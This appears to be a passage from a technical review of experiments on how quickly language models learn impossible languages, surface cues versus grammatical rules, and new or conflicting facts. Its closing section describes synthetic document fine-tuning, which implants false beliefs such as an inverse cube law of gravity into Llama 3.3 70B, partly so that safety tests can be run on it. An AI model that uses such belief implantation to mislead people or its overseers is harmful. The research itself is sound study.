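| Hop | Put the verb's ending four tokens or words too late | She read old books at home S |

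Each group of alterations had its own control. The control for the reversals was English with the marker R inserted in the same places, and the control for the hop rules put the ending directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each version and measured *perplexity* on 10,000 test sentences at many points during training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

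The curves separated after about 500 steps. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, then the fixed shuffles, then the local shuffles, where it rose with group size. Even-odd order and the local shuffle in groups of three came closest to ordinary English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversals were much closer to their control, and the hop versions differed only slightly from theirs.

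Average perplexity can hide a difference that affects only a few tokens, so Kallini and colleagues also checked how well the models predicted the displaced verb endings. All the models learned to predict them in roughly the right places. But the control model did best at every stage, and the model that had to count four tokens did better than the one that had to count four words.

Nobody can predict a random order, so some of the extra perplexity on randomly shuffled text would remain even after unlimited training and is not evidence of slow learning. All the other alterations can be undone, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on the altered text as on the control, and any gap must come from the learner.

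### What made the hard versions hard

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hard versions were hard only because they were random or more complex. The random shuffle has no order to learn, and the fixed shuffle requires a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length. They consider these failures uninformative because any learner must be bad at something. They give more weight to the finding that the model learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, which they believe a model with human-like biases would not do.

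Kallini and colleagues favor a different explanation, *information locality*: words that help predict each other tend to be close together in real languages, and GPT-2 learns short-range patterns more easily. Full reversal keeps neighboring words together, but shuffling separates them.

A later study, *Scaling Makes It Possible*, helps to separate the two explanations. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on the same kinds of altered English. Full reversal raised perplexity by 1 percent over its control, even-odd order by 30 percent and a fixed shuffle by 58 percent. Full reversal and even-odd order both follow very short rules, so rule length cannot explain the gap between them. Locality can, because even-odd order moves neighbors half a sentence apart. The fixed shuffle also separates neighbors, and its much longer rule may account for much of the added difficulty. Bowers and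 Mitchell are therefore probably right that complexity matters, but it does not explain why even-odd order is harder than full reversal.

The size of the gaps is less certain than their order. Jia and colleagues found that the four-word hop rule raised GPT-2's perplexity by 33 percent, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found minimal differences for hop rules.

The original experiment also used only English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated it with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal made it harder in only two.

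Ziv and colleagues then compared all the versions by lowest perplexity and by area under the curve. Each altered language clustered with its original. For instance, Russian, Italian and all their altered versions were harder for GPT-2 than every version of the other seven languages. They conclude that GPT-2 does not separate possible languages from impossible ones.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it compares perplexities on different texts with different vocabularies. Russian and Italian can differ for many reasons unrelated to word order, and even if the differences between languages are large, altering each language could still raise perplexity by a smaller but consistent amount. The count of 28 out of 54 avoids this problem by comparing each language with its own altered versions. But it gives tiny and large differences equal weight, and most of the curves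 almost coincided. One alteration only swapped the first and third words of each sentence, which leaves most of the text unchanged. The reported computing time also suggests a single run per version. If so, chance could have decided many of the close comparisons.

Training settings may also explain part of the disagreement. Kallini and colleagues used tokens that can be smaller than words, so their shuffles scattered the pieces of "bookshelf" across a sentence. Ziv and colleagues kept words whole by splitting the text at spaces. They also left out the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training, and they acknowledge that such choices could reverse the pattern. They argue that a reversal would count against the method, since a real link between learning speed and human language should not depend on such details. This is a serious objection to using learning speed as a measure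 of naturalness. At the least, a ranking should stay the same under a different tokenizer and learning-rate schedule before anyone treats it as a fact about the targets.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to Bowers and Mitchell that every altered version in the original experiment was harder to learn than English, not just two of them. They also argue that a model can be informative without failing at impossible languages. Its biases can be soft preferences that make some languages easier without excluding any, and the pattern of successes and failures can help reveal those preferences. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, similarly want researchers to treat learning as a matter of degree and to explain how a result about a model is supposed to bear on people.

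Futrell and Mahowald's most important point is about a 2003 experiment on people by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues. Participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. The difference appeared in brain scans, where activity in Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech, declined as people learned the impossible rules. If learning speed does not reliably separate possible from impossible grammars even in human adults, a network's failure to separate them is weak evidence about whether its biases resemble ours.

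The choice of controls is also a problem. Tim Hunter argued in 2025 that the original experiment did not compare impossible languages with ones based on *constituents*, the phrases into which a sentence divides. In the hop rules, for example, "directly after the verb" is the same kind of rule as "four words after the verb", with zero in place of four. The model learned the first rule more easily, which is evidence that short distances are easier to learn, but not that rules about phrases are easier than rules that count.

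### When the model already knows English

Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned larger, pretrained models on the altered text, which is closer to measuring naturalness for a pretrained model. The perplexity gaps between altered text and its control were mostly smaller than for GPT-2. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, even-odd order raised perplexity by 15 percent and a fixed shuffle by 37 percent, about half and two-thirds of the respective increases for GPT-2. Full reversal gave a perplexity 0.5 percent below its control. Among Qwen2.5 models, the gap for even-odd order fell from 13 percent at half a billion parameters to 10 percent at 14 billion. The random shuffle was the exception, with a gap that grew from 34 to 39 percent. This is expected if larger models are better at using word order, because the shuffle removes it.

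Jia and colleagues interpret this as a shift from grammar to meaning in larger models. But final perplexity measures how well a model learned a language, not how quickly. A model pretrained on ordinary text could need many more steps to learn reversed English and still reach the same final perplexity.

They also tried a modified optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. They report that it achieved in 200 steps what the standard one achieved in 500, and that it lowered perplexity on the altered languages by 3 to 5 percent. They tested it only on altered text, so it might have helped just as much on unaltered English. The new optimizer more than halved the number of steps with the same data, which is a reason to compare step counts only between runs that use the same optimizer.

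### Reaching a plateau and reaching a level

Two measures of learning speed can rank languages in opposite orders, even with the same model and optimizer. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 small on 10,000 simple generated sentences in three versions: natural, fully reversed, and with NOT added at the end of sentences with an odd number of words and at the beginning of the rest. They measured convergence as the step at which the loss came within 2 percent of the run's lowest value.

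| Version | Lowest loss | Steps to within 2% of it | Steps in the whole run | Reached a loss of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.80 | 120 | about 141 | Yes, by step 120 |
| Added NOT | 1.61 | 71 | about 170 | No |
| Reversed | 1.79 | 57 | about 154 | No |

Reversed English was the easiest version and natural English the hardest when difficulty was measured by steps to convergence. Natural English was the easiest when the measure was steps to a fixed loss of 1.5, because the other two versions never reached that loss. The model converged early on the altered versions because its loss stopped falling while still above 1.5. A model that learned nothing would be at its plateau from the first step, so time to plateau cannot measure naturalness unless the plateaus are equally good.

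The runs also had different lengths, so the percentages of the run at which they converged (85 for natural text, 42 for the added NOT and 37 for reversed text) are not directly comparable. Wang and Ma give each convergence point as both a step and a percentage, and the totals in the table are calculated from these. The lengths may differ because adding NOT to a sentence of five or six words makes the text almost a fifth longer, which would produce more batches. This doesn't undermine the comparison at a fixed loss, because the altered versions had more steps than natural text and still did not reach a loss of 1.5.

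The experiment is more useful as a lesson in measurement than as evidence about GPT-2. Wang and Ma ran each version once and recorded the loss during training, not on held-out sentences. They also don't specify whether GPT-2 started from random weights. If it had already learned English, that would have favored the natural sentences. When they used BabyLM instead, the added NOT made almost no difference, with a final loss of 2.73 against 2.81 for natural text, while reversed text was still clearly worse at 3.54. LSTMs trained on the same data showed little difference between any of the versions. This suggests that the agreement between LSTMs and transformers on quantifiers may not extend to grammar, though the evidence is weak with only one run each.

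Comparing how quickly a model reaches a fixed loss is fair only when the lowest loss it can reach is about the same for every version of the text. This is true of reversed text, because anyone can restore the original order, but not of randomly shuffled text.

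## Grammatical rules against surface cues in RoBERTa

The experiments so far train a network on one target at a time. Real training data often fit several targets at once, so a falling loss doesn't show which one the model is learning. For example, if every sentence labeled "yes" has both an adjective and the word "the", and the other sentences have neither, a model can get every label right by using either pattern. As in the earlier example of formal replies, test items on which the two patterns disagree show which one it uses. Researchers can then add such sentences to the training data and count how many it takes to move the model from one pattern to the other. This count measures how natural one target is compared with the other.

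### Ten sentences in ten thousand

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that learns by filling in hidden words. They paired four grammatical features, such as having an adjective or having a main verb that ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as containing "the" or Having Capitals Like This. This made 20 tasks. Here is how one of them works, with made-up sentences:

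| Sentence | Use | Has an adjective | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tired nurse slept | Training | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse slept | Training | No | No |
| A tired nurse slept | Test | Yes | No |
| The nurse slept | Test | No | Yes |

They first fine-tuned each model on control tasks, one feature at a time, to check that it could learn each one. They then fine-tuned the models on ambiguous sentences like the first two in the table and tested them on sentences like the last two. The test sentences came from different templates, and used different words where a feature depended on particular words, so memorizing the training sentences would not help. The score was a correlation that is 1 if every answer follows the grammatical rule, −1 if every answer follows the surface rule, and 0 if the answers follow neither.

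Finally, they replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with counterexamples, in which the two features disagree and the label follows the grammatical one.

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 models. They pretrained twelve themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks and on 20 ambiguous tasks, each with four amounts of counterexamples (including none), and repeated everything at three learning rates. That makes 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

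Without counterexamples, the twelve smaller-data models mostly followed the surface rules. RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule fairly often, but used the surface rule much of the time. Across the 20 tasks, models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule between 10 and 30 counterexamples, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 30 and 100. The models pretrained on a million words never switched completely. On one task, which set irregular past-tense verbs against capital letters, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1 percent counterexamples to switch, and RoBERTa-base needed only 0.1 percent.

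These counts are coarse because there were only four amounts to choose from. RoBERTa-base's pretraining text also included news and web pages, while the other models' text came only from Wikipedia and self-published books, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

Most models followed the grammatical rule rather than sentence length even without counterexamples, but it was very hard to get models to stop relying on capital letters. The same grammatical rule can therefore look natural or unnatural depending on which surface cue it competes with.

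### Rules that a model has but does not use

Models that followed surface rules could usually have learned the grammatical ones, since most models scored close to the maximum on most features in the control tasks. The exceptions were adjectives and the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep", on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models need relatively little text to represent grammatical features, but far more to start preferring them.

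*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) examined the same models with *probes*, small classifiers like those Voita and Titov trained on ELMo's frozen representations. Averaged over ten probing tasks, the models reached 90 percent of the attainable improvement with less than 20 million words of pretraining. Their preferences between grammatical rules and surface cues were still changing between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

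Besides online codelength, Voita and Titov scored probes with a version that directly counts the size of the probe. It measures the bits needed to send the trained classifier, with each weight only as precise as it needs to be, and then the labels. On the lowest layer of ELMo, the total was 163 kilobits for real parts of speech and 267 for random tags, close to the online figures of 173 and 302. So, at least in these tests, if a probe can learn a property from few examples, a small probe can also predict it.

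Zhang and colleagues found that most of the drop in codelength also came within the first 100 million words. They then split the codelength into the part needed to encode the labels with a fully trained probe and the part needed to learn the probe. On many tasks, the second part started to fall only with a lot of pretraining data. This might explain why preferences change so late, since a feature could keep getting easier to use long after a probe can read it. But the pattern did not hold on every task, and Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion from it.

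### Predicting which feature wins

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known failure of BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words are the same. About 10 percent of the training examples with this kind of overlap had the opposite label, so BERT had some evidence against relying on it. BERT also had the information it needed to answer correctly, since probes can recover who did what to whom from the model with over 90 percent accuracy.

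They hypothesized that two quantities together determine which feature a model uses. One is the *extractability* of the target compared with its rival. They measured this as the rival's online codelength divided by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The other is evidence, the share of training examples in which the rival cue is present, the target is absent and the label is "no". Such examples show that the cue is unreliable.

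The first test used a small LSTM and sequences of ten numbers. The rival cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was "the first number equals the last", the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept using the wrong cue even with a large share of counterexamples. However, the other two targets also had ratios of 0.002 or less, so this experiment compares one very easy target with three very hard ones. For the two hardest, the codelength was longer than the 200 kilobits needed to encode the 200,000 labels by guessing.

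The tests on English cover the middle of the range better. Lovering and colleagues generated 20 pairs of features from three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement. In one pair, the rival cue was a singular noun just before the verb. Both "The friends of the baker sing" and "The friends of the baker sings" have this cue, but the second is ungrammatical, which makes it a counterexample. They started with 2,000 training sentences and varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50 percent. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect, with an F-score (a measure that combines two kinds of error) above 0.99.

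The table gives the rank correlation between this share and three possible predictors:

| Model | Rival's codelength divided by target's | Target's codelength only | Rival's codelength only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The negative correlations in the first column mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract than its rival. When the target was much easier to extract, models used it without any counterexamples. With only 20 pairs, the exact correlations are uncertain. Lovering and colleagues also say they did not establish that extractability causes the preference.

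The second column is the most important for measuring naturalness. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the codelength of the target alone barely predicted how many counterexamples the model needed, while the codelength of the rival predicted this nearly as well as the ratio did. How quickly a model learns a rule from clean data may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will use that rule when the data also support a rival.

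### Decoding, learning and preferring

These experiments measure three different properties of a target. A target is *easy to decode* if a small probe can read it from the frozen model. It is *easy to learn alone* if fine-tuning on unambiguous examples teaches it quickly. It is *preferred* if the model follows it when the training data fit another target equally well. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, models pretrained on 100 million words could learn every grammatical feature but still mostly followed the surface rules.

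The papers' terms can obscure this distinction. Lovering and colleagues say that probes measure extractability, but they update all the model's weights when they calculate it. Their codelength therefore measures how easily the model learns each feature alone, and their result connects that kind of learning speed to preference.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, tested the same connection on reading comprehension, using BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the models on questions that several shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one shortcut worked. When the answer was a phrase in a passage, the models relied most on looking in the first sentence. When the answer was one of four options, they ended up relying more on whether an option contained a particular word than on how many words it shared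 with the passage.

They then calculated online codelength on sets of questions that only one shortcut could answer, which they call *Rissanen Shortcut Analysis*. The preferred shortcuts mostly had the shortest codelengths. For BERT on one dataset, the codelength was 6.3 kilobits for looking in the first sentence, 12.2 for finding the sentence most similar to the question, and 11.8 for finding a phrase of the right type. The one exception was RoBERTa on another dataset, where it preferred the first sentence even though matching sentences had a shorter codelength.

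A model may also end up preferring a different rule from the one it learned first. On the multiple-choice questions, the models relied more on shared words at first and more on the telltale word later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that transformers may be able to detect overlap from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn which word goes with the right answer in a particular dataset.

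One of their results seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. On the multiple-choice questions, the telltale word was easier to learn than word overlap, so the model should have needed more counterexamples to stop relying on it. But it needed fewer. Scores on questions with and without the shortcut became equal at 80 percent counterexamples in the training set for the telltale word, compared with 90 percent for overlap. The discrepancy probably comes from using equal scores as the criterion. If questions where overlap fails are harder for any reader, a model needs extra practice on them before its scores are equal, even if it ignores overlap. Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple sentences on which a model could be almost perfect.

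In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe the same competition in terms of *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity justifies. They trained small networks on artificial data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that did so 85 percent of the time but was 64 times larger in the input. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear ones. An image network also relied too much on the less reliable of two colored shapes when that shape was larger.

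Availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used the neural tangent kernel to study shortcuts and found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the correct label. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same kernel theory to prove, for a simplified model of the data, that early in training a network learns a frequent and strong misleading feature faster than the core feature. It also notes that methods which give each training example a single score cannot measure the strength of both features. A loss curve on ambiguous data has the same limitation.

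### Do larger and newer models behave differently?

The results from 2020 to 2022 suggest that more pretraining shifts preferences toward grammar, but they come from models that are very small by current standards. Later tests show that the amount of text is not the only thing that determines the preference. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 competition to train models on at most 100 million words, which used six of the original 20 ambiguous tasks. The organizers also fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. It averaged −0.24, which indicates a preference for surface cues, while two competition entries trained on about 100 million words averaged 0.10 and 0.24. One of these entries had a modified design and went over its text more than 450 times, and the other rearranged its text into many different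 contexts.

Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the distinction between "eager" and "likely" competed with the presence of the word "the", and −0.96 when the main verb's "-ing" competed with the order of "the" and "a".

A more serious problem is that RoBERTa-base scored −0.95 on the task that sets whether the main verb ends in "-ing" against whether the sentence contains "the". In the 2020 experiment, the same model usually followed the grammatical rule on tasks where "the" was the competing cue, and the paper's example was this kind of verb rule. The competition used its own fine-tuning settings and removed sentences with rare words. One of these changes may have caused the reversal, but a preference that can reverse like this is not a fixed property of the pretrained model.

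Tests on newer models mostly measure whether surface cues mislead them, not how many examples are needed to correct them. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models understand sentence patterns, found signs that mid-sized models used shortcuts such as choosing the nearest noun, and that larger models did so less. But *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), whose analysis includes GPT-5.1, found that accuracy fell quickly as more simple cues pointed to the same wrong answer. The older experiments mostly set one target against one rival, so they may underestimate how much evidence a model needs when several rivals agree.

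Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used sentence structure as the misleading cue. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples of facts, using one sentence structure for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a film's director. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 94 percent of the time with the usual structure and 40 percent with a structure borrowed from another kind of fact. The 1-billion-parameter model dropped similarly, from 93 to 42 percent. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the structure stayed the same.

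This is weaker evidence of a bad preference than it first appears. To avoid giving hints, Shaib and colleagues worded every sentence as a vague association between two names. If a person's name could go with a birthplace, an occupation or a native language, the sentence's structure was the only clue to which one was correct, and a sensible learner would use it. This objection applies less to their test on tweets. Without any new fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85 to 48 percent when a question about a tweet's sentiment used another task's template.

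The training method also matters, and can sometimes make a bigger difference than how often a misleading cue appears in the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models on data in which 10 or 90 percent of the examples contained such a cue. On one instruction-following task, models trained on pairs of better and worse answers averaged 40.1 percent when 10 percent of examples had the cue and 37.1 percent when 90 percent did. At 90 percent, models trained to imitate good answers averaged 32.9 percent, and models trained on answers marked good or bad averaged 39.9 percent.

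A different fine-tuning method might change a model's preference so that a target needs no counterexamples, even with the same pretrained model and data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that finds the direction of a misleading concept from the changes fine-tuning makes to an adapter's weights. It then alters the gradients so that the model does not learn to rely on the concept, though the concept stays available to the model.

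## Facts a model half knows, does not know or has reason to reject

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule by giving it new sentences. Most facts cannot be tested this way, because knowing where one town is does not help the model locate another. The model has to train on every fact it is supposed to learn, and the only new test questions are other ways of asking about those same facts. But researchers can measure how quickly the model learns each fact separately, and can check beforehand how well it knows each one.

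### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts this way for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The facts were answers to simple questions, such as where a person was born. The researchers put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling can produce a correct answer even when the model gives it a fairly low probability.

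| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Accuracy at the best epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Only random draws ever right | 17% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | No answer ever right | 36% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

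The last two columns show the model's test results on other facts after fine-tuning on 6,142 unknown facts. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

When half of the training facts were known and half unknown, the model fitted the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Results were consistent at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. By 50 epochs the model had fitted all the training facts but did worse on other questions. In the table, accuracy on highly known facts falls by 40 points, although nothing in the training set contradicted them.

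The damage grew with the number of unknown facts the model had fitted. Across all the runs, fitting unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set was associated with a drop of about 0.8 points in test accuracy, while fitting the same number of known facts was associated with a rise of about 0.7 points. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at the best epoch but prevented most of the loss at epoch 50.

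The answer to a highly known question is already the model's most probable answer in a suitable prompt, so the model mainly has to learn to give it without solved examples, whereas it has to learn the answer to an unknown question from scratch. Learning speed is supposed to reflect how close the model already is to the target, so this difference in starting point doesn't invalidate it as a measure of naturalness. But for a single fact, we may learn little more from learning speed than from the probability the model gave the answer before training, which takes less compute to measure.

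### Hallucination or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues called the new errors hallucinations and suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers its knowledge does not support. They left open whether the model had lost the old facts or only stopped using them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reinterprets the errors as forgetting.

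One study trained several models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off once the model had learned them. A model trained only on known facts showed no such decline.

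A model can learn the format without learning new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which carry information between words, the model scored 94.6 percent on the known training facts and 1.0 percent on the unknown ones. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, it scored 99.7 percent on the known facts and 94.1 percent on the unknown ones. The same unknown facts can therefore seem learnable or almost unlearnable depending on which weights researchers update.

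To find out why a model gets worse at old facts when it learns new ones, researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the invented facts in both cases. With a million invented places, accuracy on real facts fell by up to 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If the model had simply run out of capacity, the codes should have lowered accuracy just as much.

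Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece because the model represents the two names similarly. In a test with 10,000 places, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real cities. A habit of guessing could still explain the difference if the model learned to guess only about places with realistic names. However, training on realistic names also moved the internal representations of real places about twice as far as training on codes did, which favors interference.

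How fast a model learned new facts was also a poor guide to how much it forgot. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. It still learned the unknown facts at about the usual pace, but its score on old facts fell by only 2 points instead of 15.

### Timing 800 medical terms

Gekhman and colleagues reported how quickly the model fitted whole groups of facts, while *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how quickly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned individual facts. Each fact paired a medical term with its identifier in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms. Ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct identifier for 22 of the 800 terms. The paper also tested for weaker knowledge by drawing 50 random answers for each term, and counted the model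 as having *latent knowledge* of the identifier if at least one was correct.

The model then trained for 20 epochs, with five differently worded questions about each term in every epoch. By the end it had learned 71.9 percent of the identifiers. The mean time to the first correct answer was 2.9 epochs for terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 for terms without it. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those with at least 10 percent of draws correct took 1.0 epoch on average, and the rest took 3.4.

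The gap in waiting times is probably even larger than it looks. At epoch 20, the model had still not learned about 30 percent of the terms without latent knowledge. Leaving these terms out of the average or counting them as 20 epochs makes the average too low. The test probably also missed latent knowledge of some terms in this group, because if the model gives an identifier a probability of 1 percent, 50 draws will all miss it about 60 percent of the time. However, the group with latent knowledge was small, with about 60 terms judging by the reported percentages.

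*Survival analysis* compares waiting times when some are only partly observed, as when some patients are still alive at the end of a medical study. Here the event is the model's first correct answer, and the *hazard* is the chance that it comes in the next epoch if it has not come yet. Latent knowledge multiplied the estimated hazard by about 2.7. This ratio is an average over the 20 epochs, because it did not stay constant, although the analysis assumes that it does.

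*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* calls latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the comparison is not quite fair because the hazard ratios are on different scales. The ratio of 2.7 for latent knowledge compares terms that have it with terms that lack it. The ratio of 2.4 for the number of disease annotations, a sign of how often people use a term, is for each standard deviation, so a term two standard deviations above another would have almost six times the hazard. Latent knowledge may still be the more useful predictor for a measure of naturalness because it comes from the model, unlike annotation counts.

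Online codelength measures the same head start in bits. The ontology has 18,961 concepts, so a model that gave each one equal probability would need 14.2 bits to encode the correct identifier. A model that already gives the correct identifier a probability of 1 in 50 needs only 5.6 bits, so fine-tuning has 8.6 fewer bits to supply.

The identifiers are arbitrary numbers, so there was no rule to learn, and all 800 facts were in the training set. The experiment therefore measured how quickly the model memorized facts, and prior knowledge sped this up. A second experiment, with terms from a catalogue of gene functions, held some terms out of training. Of the 379 held-out terms that the model had got wrong before training, it got 22 right at some point, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. Training on other terms presumably strengthened links that the model already had.

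### Reciting a fact and using it

A model can do little with an identifier except recite it, but most facts have consequences. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use newly learned facts as well as repeat them. One invented fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has learned this should be able to state what happens below −10 °C and infer that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

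Qwen3 models were trained on such facts using either one sentence repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. Lenient grading accepted any answer that included the relevant fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, which means the models often stated the fact but failed to use it. After varied training, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

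When O'Neill and colleagues extended training on the repeated sentence to 192 steps, eight times as many as one pass over the 24 varied examples, recall stayed high but the model got no better at using the fact. Training on varied questions that only asked for the fact, without working through its consequences, cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. A learning curve based on recall would therefore have reached its threshold early and would not have shown most of the difference between the two kinds of training.

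A model that later fails to answer questions about a fact may still retain most of what it learned. The researchers taught one model 20 facts in sequence and then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1 percent of the questions correctly after training on repeated sentences and 46 percent after training on varied examples. But when models trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, they still kept a median of 69 percent of the original rise in the log-probability of that fact's sentence.

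### Facts that contradict what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues chose not to use invented facts because training on them can have different effects from training on facts the model merely doesn't know. For example, a model being trained to give London as Barack Obama's birthplace may already have learned Honolulu. Training then has to overcome the existing answer as well as teach the new one.

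Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small by current standards, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more that were either new or in conflict with existing knowledge. With full fine-tuning, conflicting facts took twice as many epochs to learn as new ones, and learning them destroyed much more of the model's unrelated knowledge.

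The factor of two may partly reflect how Clemente and colleagues made the new facts. Their example is "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", where the answer is also the person's first name. If many of the new facts were like this, they would have been easy to learn even if they had conflicted with what the model already knew.

Developers have a practical reason to teach a model such facts. For instance, a safety researcher might want a model to hold a false belief about its situation during a test, to see how it behaves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied the leading method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false fact is true. A language model then proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, suggests ideas for each type, writes the documents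 and revises them. Slocum and colleagues usually made 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
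| Events before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues call a belief *deep* if the implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. To test this, they first checked whether the model used the fact in related work. For instance, they asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to criticize a text containing the fact, or having another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model represented the fact internally as true.

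Models used most of the plausible facts in related tasks, defended them in arguments and represented them much as they represented true statements. The egregious facts were brittle. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

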